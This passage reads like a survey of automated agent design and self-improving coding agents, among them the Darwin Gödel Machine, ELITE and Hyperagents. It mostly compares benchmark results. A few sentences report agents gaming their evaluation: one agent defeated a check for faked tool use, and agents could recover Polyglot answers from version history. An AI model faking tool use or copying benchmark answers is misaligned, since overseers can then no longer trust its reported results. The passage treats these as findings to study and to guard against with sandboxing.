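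1. **Selection.** The program draws a workflow from the best few and the blank starting one.
2. **Expansion.** A model makes one change to it, after reading which earlier changes to that workflow helped or hurt, along with logs of its wrong answers.
3. **Evaluation.** The program runs the new workflow five times on the validation questions and averages the scores.
4. **Backpropagation.** The program records the change and its result with the parent, for the next time the parent comes up.

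The chance of drawing workflow i, with score sᵢ, out of n candidates is

P(i) = λ/n + (1 − λ) · exp(α(sᵢ − s_max)) / Σⱼ exp(α(sⱼ − s_max)).

The first term gives every candidate an equal share, and the second gives higher-scoring candidates a larger one. With λ = 0.2, α = 0.4 and scores in percentage points, workflows scoring 55.1, 53.8, 53.1 and 48.7 have a 43%, 27%, 22% and 8% chance of being selected. The last is the blank starting workflow, which keeps a small chance so that the search can restart from it.

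Those four scores come from a real search on hard problems from the MATH dataset. The blank workflow scored 48.7%. Adding Programmer in round 2 raised this to 52.4%, adding Ensemble in round 3 raised it to 52.8%, and adding a detailed written solution as another candidate answer in round 5 raised it to 55.1%. No later round scored higher. Adding Ensemble to the blank workflow without Programmer lowered the score to 43.4%.

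The same search shows how rough these comparisons are. The designer proposed adding Ensemble to the round-2 workflow three times in almost identical words, and the resulting workflows scored 52.8%, 52.4% and 47.2%. That spread is larger than the difference in score between rounds 3 and 5. The designer also repeated itself despite having a record of earlier edits.

### AFlow's results and the price of operators

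In AFlow, Claude 3.5 Sonnet designed workflows in up to 20 rounds, and GPT-4o mini ran them. Across six benchmarks in question answering, coding and maths, AFlow averaged 80.3%. GPT-4o mini averaged 72.8% when asked directly, and the best hand-made method, a vote among five chains of thought, averaged 76.0%. The gain over the best hand-made method was largest on MBPP, a set of short Python exercises (83.4% against 73.6%), and smallest on GSM8K (93.5% against 92.8%).

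Meta Agent Search averaged 67.2% in the same comparison, worse than using no workflow. This is odd because its archive normally starts with chain-of-thought, which averaged 74.7% by itself. The run may have returned a new agent that did well only on the validation questions. The figure comes from the developers of a rival method, so it is weak evidence about Meta Agent Search in general.

Operators save the designer from reinventing and debugging common steps, so one short edit can add a working code runner. On GSM8K, they helped AFlow find good workflows sooner, but it still reached a final score of 93.1% without them. In that run, the designer wrote its own version of Ensemble, with three solution methods and a fourth call to choose among them. GSM8K is a weak test of operators, though, because GPT-4o mini scored 92.7% with no workflow.

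The restrictions also rule some agents out. For instance, AFlow cannot send easy questions to a cheaper model because the model is fixed. *ADIAS* (2026) compares design spaces of different sizes and finds drawbacks to both small and large ones. SkillOpt, which edits only an instruction document, did much worse than the other methods because it could not add missing mechanisms. DGM-H, which can rewrite any of its own code, did very well on the household tasks of ALFWorld but did not consistently beat the more restricted systems. The paper's explanation is that useful designs are rare among all possible programs, so a small evaluation budget finds few of them. *ADIAS* also proposes a competing system that searches the full code space.

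### How much history the designer should see

Zhang, Xiang and colleagues blame Meta Agent Search's poor result on its prompt, which accumulates irrelevant material because it includes every earlier design in full. Only a score and a position in the list distinguish the designs.

El and colleagues tested this by changing only the designs given to the meta agent. The best agents averaged 52.2% on held-out questions when it was given all earlier designs, 55.9% when it was given only the seven starting designs, and 55.2% when it was given the seven best designs so far. Providing the full history was therefore worse than providing none of the search's own discoveries. Providing the best designs gave slightly higher scores on the questions that guided the search, but that advantage disappeared on new ones. Most of the harm from the full history came from MGSM. Without MGSM, the averages are 55.9%,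 57.2% and 55.8%, in the same order, a small difference for three runs.

A stronger designer may learn more from earlier scaffolds if it can choose what to read about them. *Meta-Harness* (Lee, Nair and colleagues, 2026) stores the code, scores and full logs of every earlier scaffold as files. A coding agent, Claude Code with Opus 4.6, searches these files before it writes the next scaffold. In the most demanding setting, the agent opened a median of 82 files per iteration. On text classification, its scaffolds had a median accuracy of 34.6% when it could see only earlier code and scores, 34.9% when it also had summaries written by a model, and 50.0% when it could read the full logs.

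The two studies are compatible. El and colleagues' GPT-4o had to read dozens of programs at once and had no logs in which to find the reasons for their scores, while Opus 4.6 could look up a particular failure. Lee and colleagues think their approach became practical only around early 2026, when coding agents had improved enough.

### Whether a designed agent repays its cost

Designing an agent costs a fixed amount, and running it costs something for every question. El and colleagues compare agents by cost per correct answer. Suppose the search costs D. The hand-made agent costs c per question and gets a share p right, and the designed agent costs c′ and gets p′ right. The designed agent becomes cheaper per correct answer once the number of questions n satisfies

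(D + n·c′) / (n·p′) < c/p, or n > D / (c·p′/p − c′).

The second form holds only if c·p′/p is larger than c′, so accuracy must rise by a larger factor than the running cost. In a hypothetical case, a hand-made agent costs 1 cent per question and gets 60% right, while a designed one gets 72% right. The designed agent must then cost less than 1.2 cents per question. A $20 search pays off after 20,000 questions if the designed agent costs 1.1 cents per question, but never pays off if it costs 1.3 cents.

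In El and colleagues' experiments, designed agents cost more to run on average than the starting designs. Measured by cost per correct answer, the search paid off on DROP and MMLU after about 15,000 questions, but only in the version that ignored its earlier designs. It never paid off on MGSM or GPQA. This measure undervalues a designed agent when the user needs a particular question answered correctly, because two cheap correct answers score better than one expensive one.

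A search can also pay for itself by letting a small model replace a large one. On the HumanEval coding test, GPT-4o scored 93.9% for $0.64 when answering directly, while GPT-4o mini with an AFlow workflow scored 94.7% for $0.05. The difference in score is about one of the 131 problems. *Designing Domain-Specific Agents via Hierarchical Task Abstraction Mechanism* (2025) reports a cost of about $44 for one AFlow search on a different task. If the HumanEval search cost the same, the savings would cover it after roughly 10,000 problems. *MetaAgent* (2025) reports that its automatically designed systems used fewer tokens per task than the human-designed MetaGPT, although the test covered only 11 tasks.

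Both kinds of cost have since fallen. *SelfSearch* (2026) reports ten-generation searches for $6.52 with GPT-5.6 Sol and $4.03 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, excluding the final benchmark tests. *Do We Always Need Query-Level Workflows?* (2026) replaces most trial runs with the model's own calibrated predictions of how a workflow will score. This reduced token use by up to 83% and lowered performance by 0.61% on average. *Rethinking the Value of Multi-Agent Workflow* (2026) finds that running an AFlow workflow costs less when one model plays all the roles in a single conversation, because the model can reuse its earlier processing. Accuracy stays about the same.

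Even a cheaper search is worthwhile only if it improves the agent enough, and with recent models the gain can be small. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) evolved a well-made scaffold on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 command-line tasks, and averaged the results over three models. The share of tasks solved at the first attempt rose from 67.6% to 69.7% when the tasks' own tests guided the search, but fell from 68.2% to 67.4% without those tests.

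### The designer does not improve

The designer stays the same in all of these searches while the agents change. Meta Agent Search uses the same model, instructions and two self-checks at iteration 30 as at iteration 1, and only the archive has grown. The best ARC agent it produced wrote five drafts, tested them and revised the survivors. That would also be a sensible way to write agents, but the meta agent kept writing one draft at a time. Lee and colleagues expect their system to improve as better coding agents come out, but that improvement would come from outside the search.

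Hu and colleagues suggest that a search could also improve the meta agent, since it is itself an agent made of code and prompts. This is most likely to help when the tasks require the same skill as designing agents. An agent that gets better at repairing software might also get better at writing agents, since its own scaffold is software, but improving at reading comprehension may not have that effect. The Darwin Gödel Machine relies on this overlap, and its developers also compared it with a version that had a fixed designer.

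## Agents that edit their own code

An agent that repairs software can also edit its own code, in which case the meta agent and the task agent are the same program. The idea of a self-improving program predates language models, and its early form had a much stricter rule for accepting changes.

### The Gödel Machine

Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, described a program that may rewrite any part of itself, but only after proving that the rewrite will pay off. It starts with two parts. A problem solver acts on the outside world and collects rewards. A proof searcher works through pairs, each made up of a candidate rewrite and an attempted proof that the rewrite is useful. The proofs start from axioms that describe the hardware, the rewards, the environment and the program's own initial code. A useful rewrite is one that raises the expected sum of future rewards,

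u = E[r(t) + r(t+1) + … + r(T)],

where t is the current time step and T is the last one. When the searcher proves that making a rewrite now gives a higher u than leaving the code alone, the program carries it out. The rewrite may replace the problem solver, the proof searcher or both.

The proof must also show that rewriting the code now is better than waiting, because a program that leaves its code unchanged keeps searching and may find a better rewrite later. Schmidhuber concludes that every accepted rewrite is globally optimal, given the axioms and the available resources, so the program can't get stuck on a small improvement that rules out a larger one.

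The drawback is that many good changes can't be proved to be improvements. Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that any consistent formal system rich enough for arithmetic contains true statements it cannot prove. Even with unlimited computing power, the machine must therefore ignore improvements whose value it can't prove, and a real machine must also ignore those whose proofs take too long to find. In *New Millennium AI and the Convergence of History* (2006), Schmidhuber wrote that no practical implementation of the machine existed yet.

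### Tests in place of proofs

The Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM) keeps the self-rewriting program but drops the requirement to prove that each edit helps. Such a proof is difficult because an edit's effect depends on how a particular language model responds to it, and nobody has axioms that describe this response. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a tool for running tests, which may confuse a coding agent if it was designed for a different project's setup, even though such a tool seems sure to help. The DGM therefore makes the edit, runs the new agent on benchmark tasks and records the score.

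Schmidhuber's proof covers all the later effects of a rewrite, including its effects on future rewrites, whereas a benchmark score measures only how well an agent repairs other people's software on the tasks in the test. Zhang and colleagues connect the two with what they call a key assumption, that better coding brings better self-editing. In its announcement, *The Darwin Gödel Machine*, Sakana AI, which built the system with a laboratory at the University of British Columbia, presents this assumption as something the results have shown.

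The DGM adds any child that still works to its archive, even if the child doesn't beat its parent. A low score only reduces the child's chance of becoming a parent itself.

### One step of the DGM

The first agent has two tools. One runs shell commands, and the other views, creates and overwrites files.

1. The search program picks a parent, favouring agents with high scores and few children.
2. It sends a diagnosing model, OpenAI's o1, the parent's code and the record of one task that the parent failed. The record contains the parent's log, its attempted fix, the hidden tests and their results.
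3. The diagnosing model summarizes what went wrong, lists possible improvements to the agent, picks one and writes it up as a feature request. Its instructions rule out improvements that would help with only one issue or one project.
4. The parent receives the request as an ordinary coding task, with its own repository as the code to change.
5. The program runs the resulting child on ten tasks to check that it can still edit code. If it can, it goes on to 50 more, and the most promising agents on SWE-bench get another 140.

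A child agent that can no longer edit code can neither solve coding tasks nor produce children. On SWE-bench, 51.3% of the children passed the check that they could still edit code.

The agent edits itself only in step 4. o1 chooses what to change, using a fixed prompt, and the agent cannot modify the loop that picks parents and stores children. *SelfSearch* therefore classifies the DGM as having an evolving task agent but no evolving meta agent. That seems too strict, because the agent that writes each change does evolve. However, o1's diagnosis of what to change does not improve during the search.

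Giving o1 the hidden tests could leak answers into the feature requests. Zhang and colleagues read the logs and edits and found no sign of this, although in a separate experiment an agent did defeat a check for faked tool use. They ran all edits and tests in isolated containers with time limits. In the notes to their released code, they warn that it runs untrusted, model-written programs, which may do damage even without malicious intent.

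### The new edit tool at node 24

Zhang and colleagues number the agents in the archive from 0, and node 24 was the most influential early agent on SWE-bench. The first agent's edit tool could only overwrite a whole file. To change one line of a 2,000-line file, the model had to reproduce the other 1,999 lines exactly, which was slow and gave it many chances to break something.

The feature request that matches node 24's code was to replace the "edit" command with "str_replace", though the paper seems to print this request under another agent's heading. The new command takes the exact text to remove and the text to put in its place. If the old text occurs exactly once in the file, the tool makes the change. Otherwise, it returns an error and leaves the file unchanged.

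If the model tries to change "return a - b" to "return a + b", but "return a - b" appears in two functions, the tool rejects the edit, and the model has to quote enough of the surrounding code to identify the right one. The parent wrote five tests along with the tool. One supplies a file with three identical lines and checks that the tool changes none of them.

An earlier agent, node 6, had also tried to make small edits possible. It kept the old command and added separate modes for editing by line and by token, each with its own list of actions. It also blocked an edit if the first or last three lines of the file changed too much. Node 6 scored 23.3% and node 24 scored 40.5%. Node 24's simpler tool is probably easier for a model to use, but the two scores aren't directly comparable. Node 24's parent could already view a chosen range of lines, while node 6 started from the original tool.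 Node 6 was also tested on only 60 tasks, and node 24 on 200.

Many later agents descended from node 24, and they used its tool on their own code as well as on the benchmark. The assumption behind the DGM is most plausible for this kind of edit. Other edits in the winning lineage changed the workflow. One makes the agent try again, up to three attempts in total, if its fix is empty or changes only test files. Later versions make several attempts at a task and have a model choose the best.

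### What the runs gained

Zhang and colleagues ran the DGM for 80 iterations on each benchmark, with one new agent per iteration. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote all the edits and attempted the SWE-bench tasks, while o3-mini attempted the Polyglot tasks. The table gives percentage scores on the tasks that guided the search, up to 200 for SWE-bench Verified and 50 for Polyglot.

| Agent | SWE-bench Verified | Polyglot |
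|---|---|---|
| First agent | 20.0 | 14.0 |
| Best from the DGM | 50.0 | 38.0 |
| Best with a fixed designer | 39.0 | 28.0 |

On all 225 Polyglot exercises, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The best agent had scored 38.0% on the smaller set, and a drop like this is expected because it was chosen for that score. On SWE-bench, the search roughly matched the hand-built OpenHands, the best open-source agent whose results the SWE-bench team had checked, which scored 51.0% on the same 200 tasks with the same model.

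The last row of the table tests whether self-editing matters. If p is the parent, c the child and g₀ the first agent, the DGM computes

c = p.modify(p),

and the comparison computes

c = g₀.modify(p).

In the second version, the first agent makes every edit, as in Meta Agent Search, and the archive still grows. This version achieved 19 of the 30 points gained on SWE-bench and 14 of the 24 gained on Polyglot, so more than half of the gain did not require the editing agent to improve.

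The rest is harder to interpret. About 41 of the DGM's 80 children on SWE-bench could still edit code, compared with 26 of the fixed designer's. That supports the claim that better coding agents are better at editing agents. But the DGM also had more working agents to choose from as a result, and its run cost about twice as much. The fixed designer also had to keep using the tool that overwrites whole files, so the DGM's advantage could come largely from one good tool rather than from improvements that build on each other. On Polyglot, the gap is only five tasks. Three DGM runs on that benchmark averaged 40.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.3 points, but Zhang and colleagues report no repeat runs of the fixed designer.

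### The Self-Improving Coding Agent

*A Self-Improving Coding Agent* (Robeyns, Szummer and Aitchison, 2025) describes a similar system built at about the same time. The best agent so far looks through the archive of earlier agents and their results, decides what to improve and writes the next version, so the system needs no separate diagnosing model.

The best agent is the one with the highest utility, which combines accuracy, cost and speed:

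U = 0.5 · score + 0.25 · (1 − cost/$10) + 0.25 · (1 − time/300 s).

The utility counts cost and time per problem, up to the limits in the formula, and halves if the agent runs out of time. Saving a dollar or 30 seconds per problem raises the utility as much as gaining five percentage points of accuracy. A search that scores only accuracy would rank an agent higher for solving slightly more tasks, even at several times the price.

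The starting agent was much more elaborate than the DGM's. It could hand parts of a job to sub-agents, and a second model checked every 30 seconds whether it had got stuck or drifted off the task. Over 15 iterations, the agent's score on 50 SWE-bench Verified tasks rose from 17% to 51%, with a high of 53% at iteration 14. The score fell from 44% at iteration 12 to 27% at iteration 13, but the drop didn't carry over because each edit starts from the best agent so far, even if it isn't the latest.

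Here too the first agent could only overwrite files, and an early improvement was a tool for smaller edits. At iteration 9 the agent added a tool that parses the code to find where a name is defined. Scores on LiveCodeBench, a set of competition-style programming problems, rose only from 65% to 71%.

Robeyns and colleagues also tried the method on competition maths and graduate-level science questions, but it brought little improvement. The main agent often passed the question to a sub-agent running o3-mini. By itself, o3-mini scores 87% on the maths test and 79% on the science test, while the whole starting agent averaged 76%. Robeyns and colleagues suspect that some reasoning steps added during the search interrupted reasoning that o3-mini already did well.

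### What an edit can learn from other attempts

In the DGM, each edit starts from one failure on one task. A single log can be a poor guide, since it may not show whether the agent has a general weakness or had bad luck. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mendel Gödel Machine*, published in August, use more of what the archive already contains. Their system has three mutation operators:

- **Clonal mutation** uses one failed attempt, as the DGM does.
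- **Reaction-norm mutation** uses the same agent's attempts at two tasks, at least one of them a failure. In biology, a reaction norm is the range of results that one set of genes produces in different environments.
- **Cross-lineage hybridization** uses two attempts at the same task by agents from different lineages. If one of them succeeded, the agent that failed edits itself with the successful log as a guide. It copies no code from the other agent.

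Suppose an agent fails a Go exercise, and the log shows that it never ran the tests. An editor that sees only this log might add advice about Go. If it also sees the agent fail a Rust exercise without running the tests, a general rule about testing looks like the better fix. A log from another lineage, in which the agent solved the Go exercise, could add the missing detail, such as that the agent first looked up the test command in the project's files.

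The search has already produced the extra logs, so they require no new test runs. The program gives more weight to tasks that at least one agent has already failed, so that different lineages attempt some of the same tasks.

Liu and colleagues explain the expected benefit with a simple model. A scaffold has many parts, some of them broken, and a task succeeds only if every part it relies on works. After a failure, the editor picks one of the suspect parts and tries to repair it. The chance that an edit fixes something is

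p = s · (broken suspects / all suspects),

where s is the chance of repairing a broken part once the editor has picked it. If the failed task relies on five parts, one of them is broken and s is 0.6, then p is 0.12. If a second failed task shares only two of those parts, including the broken one, p rises to 0.3. A successful attempt by another agent can narrow the list in a similar way.

The argument depends on the two failures having the same cause. If their causes differ, the broken part may lie outside the overlap, and the second log is misleading. In Liu and colleagues' simulation of the search, their method lost its advantage over its closest rival when they assumed that the extra logs didn't improve the diagnosis. Only experiments with real agents can show whether the extra logs improve it.

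Those experiments used Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a small open model. The comparison system was the Huxley-Gödel Machine, a successor to the DGM that scores an agent partly by its descendants' performance and bases each edit on one failure. Both systems started from the same agent, made 24 edits and ran 200 task attempts. The table gives scores in percent on fixed sets of 60 tasks.

| System | Polyglot | SWE-bench Verified |
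|---|---|---|
| First agent | 50.8 | 68.3 |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine | 77.9 | 73.3 |
| Mendel Gödel Machine | 93.2 | 78.3 |
| Without reaction-norm mutation | 79.7 | not tested |
| Without cross-lineage hybridization | 74.6 | not tested |

The lead on Polyglot is about nine exercises, which is substantial given that both systems had the same number of edits and attempts. On SWE-bench Verified, the lead is three tasks. The last two rows are a little odd because, if each new operator helped by itself, removing one should leave part of the gain, but both reduced versions scored about the same as the Huxley-Gödel Machine. Either the operators work much better together or the run that reached 93.2% was lucky. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the expense limited them to few independent runs.

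With 25 agents and 200 attempts, each agent averaged only eight tasks. Eight results are enough to identify a broken agent but hardly enough to rank two working ones, so most of the difference between the systems probably comes from the quality of the edits. Two later systems don't use benchmark scores during the search.

### SelfSearch

When an agent edits its own code, it leaves a record of which files it opened, which commands failed and where it lost track. *SelfSearch* uses these records in place of benchmark results. The first agent is adapted from the DGM's, again with a tool that overwrites whole files. It edits itself twice to produce two starting records, and the search program discards the edits but keeps the records. Two lineages then run for ten generations. One has instructions to add missing capabilities, and the other to get better at changing course when a plan fails. In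 each generation, both agents read the two latest records, edit themselves and check their own changes. Neither sees a benchmark task. The program does not rank the agents, and it returns the last one in each lineage.

In the GPT version, GPT-5.6 Sol did the editing and GPT-5.6 Luna attempted the benchmark tasks. In the other, DeepSeek V4 Pro did the editing and DeepSeek V4 Flash attempted the tasks. SWE-bench Multilingual is a set of repair tasks in languages other than Python. Scores are percentages, and each pair lists the capability lineage first.

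| Benchmark | GPT, first agent | GPT, final agents | DeepSeek, first agent | DeepSeek, final agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (120 tasks) | 75.0 | 77.5 and 75.0 | 81.7 | 86.7 and 86.7 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual (60 tasks) | 53.3 | 60.0 and 58.3 | 68.3 | 66.7 and 73.3 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (89 tasks) | 43.8 | 55.1 and 44.9 | 65.2 | 73.0 and 71.9 |

Ten of the twelve results beat the starting score, though several did so by only a few tasks. In a further test with longer reasoning and looser limits, DeepSeek's capability agent solved 73 of the 89 Terminal-Bench tasks, matching Codex, the best of nine scaffolds in a public comparison using the same model.

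In both versions, agents in the capability lineage added exact-text replacement in the first generation, the same kind of tool that the DGM found at node 24. The final agents used it on 71% to 79% of the benchmark tasks. Agents added some of the other tools after having trouble with the records. In one DeepSeek lineage, the agent shortened long search results by keeping the beginning and end of each line, which could hide the matching text in the middle. The agent in the other lineage saw this in the record and centred the excerpt on the match. The GPT agents spent several generations refining a tool for reading editing records but never used it on a benchmark task.

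*SelfSearch* also reports a fixed-designer test on SWE-bench Verified. When the first agent made all the edits, the average score of the two lineages fell from 76.2% to 74.6% with GPT and from 86.7% to 83.8% with DeepSeek. Removing the records had a similar effect. These differences are two to four tasks out of 120, much smaller than the DGM's 11-point difference. A likely reason is that the 2026 models can edit a repository competently even with poor tools.

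The comparison with score-guided search is weaker. *SelfSearch* compares its agents with those from two searches that each made ten revisions and scored every revision on ten development tasks. On other tasks, the score-guided agents did about as well as the SelfSearch agents, with neither side ahead in every case. But each development task was worth ten points, so selection in those searches was based on very rough scores. The budgets were also unequal. The developers introduced some human selection too, by refining the search instructions in pilot runs after reading the agents' edits, though without running benchmarks.

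### Combining edits without scoring them

*Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* (Ren, Rong and colleagues, 2026) presents Explore-then-Integrate (ELITE), a method that neither proves nor scores the changes made in each generation. Schmidhuber, a co-author, had proposed 23 years earlier that a program should prove the value of each change.

1. The current agent's model reads the agent's code and writes seven proposals, each aimed at a specific weakness.
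2. It implements each proposal separately, starting from the same parent, which gives seven children.
3. Automatic checks reject children that don't compile, don't load or change files they shouldn't.
4. The model compares the remaining children and decides which changes work together, which overlap and which conflict or are incomplete.
5. It writes a new version of the parent that contains the compatible changes.
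6. Stricter checks test whether the new agent can call its tools and complete a basic run. If it fails, the parent stays for another generation.

In one generation, a child changed the command-line tool to report each command's exit status, the number that shows whether the command failed. Another child made the tool read output continuously, so that long output no longer caused a timeout. When tested on a command that printed 100,000 lines and then failed, the first child timed out, and the second returned the output but didn't report the failure. A version with both changes returned the output and reported the failure.

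Ren and colleagues compared ELITE with the DGM and the Huxley-Gödel Machine. All three started from the same agent and used DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The DGM and the Huxley-Gödel Machine, whose searches are guided by scores, used 60 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a harder set of software repairs, while ELITE used no tasks. Scores are percentages. The first four rows after the starting agent are averages of three runs, except the row for choosing by score, which comes from one run.

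| Method | SWE-bench Pro | SWE-bench Verified | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|---|
| First agent | 60.0 | 64.0 | 64.0 |
| DGM | 86.7 | 63.3 | 62.7 |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine | 88.3 | 65.3 | 64.7 |
| ELITE | 85.6 | 73.3 | 69.3 |
| ELITE, choosing the best child by score | 91.7 | 70.0 | 62.0 |
| ELITE without the automatic checks | 59.4 | 51.3 | 45.3 |

ELITE nearly matched the score-guided searches on the SWE-bench Pro tasks that had guided them, and it did better on the other two benchmarks. Its search used no task attempts, while the others used about 800 each. With a second model, Qwen-3.7-Plus, ELITE trailed by more on SWE-bench Pro (45.6% against 50.0% for the DGM) but again led on the other two.

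### How much selection a search needs

The last row of that table shows that a search needs at least basic selection. Without checks that the agent still works, ELITE ended up worse than it started. The DGM's editing check serves the same purpose, and nearly half of the DGM's children failed it. In one ELITE run that Ren and colleagues examined closely, the first round of checks rejected seven of 48 children, six of them by mistake. The two systems use different checks, but the contrast suggests that newer models break their own code much less often.

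Ranking the working agents seems to matter less when the first agent has obvious faults. After the same run, Ren and colleagues scored the seven children from the first successful round. Six scored between 76.7% and 83.3% on SWE-bench Pro, up from the parent's 60.0%, and the seventh scored 3.3%. Choosing almost any child except the seventh would have produced most of the final gain. The combined agent scored 81.7%, slightly below the best child.

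Scores become more useful once the easy improvements are gone. The next four accepted updates in that run added only five points in total, and two of them lowered performance. ELITE accepted those two because the new agents still worked, whereas a search with reliable scores could have returned to the better version. Choosing children by score also gave the highest result on SWE-bench Pro, 91.7%, although the choice relied on 30 tasks from that benchmark and the advantage didn't extend to the other two benchmarks.

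ELITE also improved a better starting agent, one with fewer easy gains left. Ren and colleagues ran ELITE on mini-swe-agent, an established scaffold, with Claude Opus 5.5. The SWE-bench Pro score rose from 71.7% to 73.3% after the first accepted update, 80.0% after the third and 83.3% after the sixth. Most of the gain came after the first update, so unscored edits can build on each other, at least in this single run on 60 tasks.

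## Agents that also edit their method of improvement

An agent can get better at its tasks without getting better at improving itself. The DGM relies on these two skills overlapping in coding, but in other domains they need not overlap. For example, an agent that learns to write better poems is no better at finding faults in its own code. The DGM also leaves its diagnosing step fixed.

Some systems therefore let the search edit the method of improvement as well. Promptbreeder did this for its edit requests, which are only a sentence or so long. The survey by Ren and colleagues traces the idea to EURISKO, a 1980s program that stored its own rules of thumb as code and could rewrite and test them. EURISKO depended heavily on its user to judge the results and weed out bad rules.

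### The Self-Taught Optimizer

An early version with a language model came from Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)*. They wrote a short Python program called an improver, which takes a scoring function u, a solution s and a language model L, and returns a new solution:

s′ = I(u, s, L).

The seed improver asks the model for several better versions of s, scores them with u and returns the best. Because an improver is itself a program, it can also work on its own code. For that it needs a way to score improvers, which Zelikman and colleagues call the meta-utility. It is the average score of the solutions that an improver produces on n training tasks:

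û(I) = (1/n) · [u₁(I(u₁, s₁, L)) + … + uₙ(I(uₙ, sₙ, L))].

Round t then computes I(t) = I(t−1)(û, I(t−1), L), which works as follows.

1. The current improver asks the model for new versions of the improver's code.
2. Each new version tries to improve the solutions to the training tasks, and its average result is its score.
3. The current improver returns the version it judges best, which runs the next round.

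The main test used strings of ten bits. A hidden rule labels each string, for example by whether positions 2, 5 and 9 contain an odd number of ones, but some labels are wrong. A solution is a program that learns from labelled strings and predicts the true labels of new ones. With GPT-4, the seed improver's solutions were about 61% accurate, and average accuracy over five runs rose during the first three rounds of self-improvement.

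GPT-4 edited the improver without access to the bit puzzle, so it could not write puzzle-specific tricks into the code. That may be why one of the edited improvers also worked on five other problems. It scored 75.1% on random 3-SAT, where a program must satisfy many logical conditions at once, and 22.1% on a difficult assignment problem, while the seed improver scored 21.2% and 20.6%. GPT-4 often had the improver keep a list of its best attempts and develop those further, and it also tried genetic algorithms.

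With weaker models, the improvers got worse on average. Only 12% of 25 runs with GPT-3.5 gained at least 3%, and Mixtral, an open model, declined more slowly because most of its edits did very little. One GPT-3.5 strategy replaced pieces of code at random, with a low probability per line, which often left a short puzzle solution working but broke the longer improver. The meta-utility couldn't rule out such an edit because it measures how well an improver works on tasks, not on improvers. STOP also kept only one improver at a time, so it had no earlier version to return to after a bad round.

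### One program that can edit all of itself

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperagents*, extended the DGM beyond coding. A hyperagent is a single Python program that contains a task agent and a meta agent, and the meta agent can rewrite any of it, including its own code. Their system, DGM-H, keeps the DGM's growing archive but drops the fixed diagnosis. If d is the diagnosing step, p the parent and c the child, the DGM computes

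c = p.modify(p, d(p)),

and DGM-H computes

c = p.modify(p, archive).

The meta agent can look through earlier agents and their results and choose what to change.

The first hyperagent is deliberately simple. Its task agent makes one model call and returns the response. Its meta agent has a shell and a file editor. It receives the location of earlier results and the number of iterations left, but its instruction is only to modify any part of the codebase, with no stated goal. Later agents can change the prompts, tools, memory, error handling and number of model calls on both sides. The following stay fixed:

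- the weights of the models;
- the tasks and the evaluator;
- the number of iterations and the time limit for each;
- the rule for picking parents, except in one side experiment.

### Results on paper review, robots and code

Zhang and colleagues ran each method five times, for 100 iterations per run, on two kinds of task at once. In paper review, the agent reads a machine learning paper and predicts whether a conference accepted it. In robot reward design, it writes a reward function, which is code that scores a simulated four-legged robot's behaviour while the robot learns by trial and error. During the search, the robot had to walk forward. In the final test, the agent had to write a new reward function that would get the robot's torso as high as possible.

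Claude Sonnet 4.5 made the edits and wrote the reward functions, and GPT-4o judged the papers. The table gives median scores on held-out tasks. In paper review, a perfect score would be 1.

| Method | Paper review | Robot reward design |
|---|---|---|
| First agent | 0.0 | 0.060 |
| Original DGM | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| DGM customised by hand | 0.590 | 0.348 |
| DGM-H with a fixed meta agent | 0.0 | 0.213 |
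| DGM-H without an archive | 0.0 | 0.116 |
| DGM-H | 0.710 | 0.372 |
| Existing solution, no search | 0.630 | 0.348 |

The rise from 0.0 to 0.710 in paper review overstates the improvement. The first agent scored zero because its answers were in the wrong format and it had no code to convert them. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that this score does not measure GPT-4o's ability to judge papers, and that part of the early gain came from learning the format. A fairer starting point is about 0.5, because one evolved agent that accepted 99% of the papers was right 49% of the time. The existing solution, a reviewer prompt from an earlier project, scored 0.630. DGM-H's median is better by eight papers out of 100, but its confidence interval, 0.590 to 0.750, includes the existing solution's score.

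The formatting problem also distorts the comparisons with reduced versions of DGM-H. Without an archive, the median is 0.0, but the confidence interval extends to 0.560, so at least one run got well past the formatting problem. The robot scores are more informative. DGM-H scored significantly higher than both reduced versions, which suggests that editing the meta agent and keeping an archive each helped. However, the fixed meta agent is a weak baseline because its instruction didn't state a goal.

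Zhang and colleagues rewrote the DGM's diagnosing prompt to suit the new tasks, and this hand-customised version scored far better than the original, making it a much stronger baseline. DGM-H had a higher median than the hand-customised DGM on both tasks, but neither difference was statistically significant. With five runs per method, only large and consistent differences would be. The result suggests that DGM-H can do about as well as a hand-customised system without the manual work.

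In the robot test, a reward for torso height alone teaches the robot to stand as tall as it can, which scores 0.348. Jumping gets the torso higher, but the robot first has to crouch, which briefly lowers its reward. The customised DGM's agents often wrote rewards that led the robot only to stand, while DGM-H's agents nearly always wrote rewards that led it to jump.

On coding, DGM-H had no clear advantage. Zhang and colleagues ran it for 80 iterations with the original DGM's models and settings, and its median score on the full Polyglot benchmark rose from 0.084 to 0.267. The DGM had gained slightly less but finished higher, at 0.307. This is plausible because the DGM's fixed diagnosis was designed for coding. In *Reflections on Trusting Trust, Revisited*, Roesner and Kohno (2026) found that three open-weight models, including DeepSeek V4 Pro, produced only empty or broken edits in this system.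 They also found that agents could recover the Polyglot answers from the version history, though the older models in the original runs may not have done so.

### Measuring the ability to improve

A high task score doesn't show whether the meta agent has improved, since the task agent may simply have had more rounds of editing. Zhang and colleagues therefore introduced a separate measure, improvement@k. A meta agent M starts from a task agent A and produces k new task agents, without editing itself. Then

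imp@k = S(A*) − S(A),

where S is the score on held-out tasks and A* is the new agent with the best validation score. If A scores 0.20 and the best of 50 new agents scores 0.45, imp@50 is 0.25.

They applied it to grading solutions to Olympiad-level maths problems, a kind of task that the search had not used. The agent reads a problem, a proposed solution, a reference solution and grading guidelines, and gives 0, 1, 6 or 7 points. Its score is how often it agrees with human experts.

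Zhang and colleagues took one hyperagent whose descendants had improved quickly from each of the five earlier runs on papers and robots. To score a candidate, they multiplied each descendant's gain over it by 0.6 for every generation separating the two, then averaged the results. A child that scored 0.20 higher than the candidate counted for 0.12, and a grandchild with the same lead counted for 0.072.

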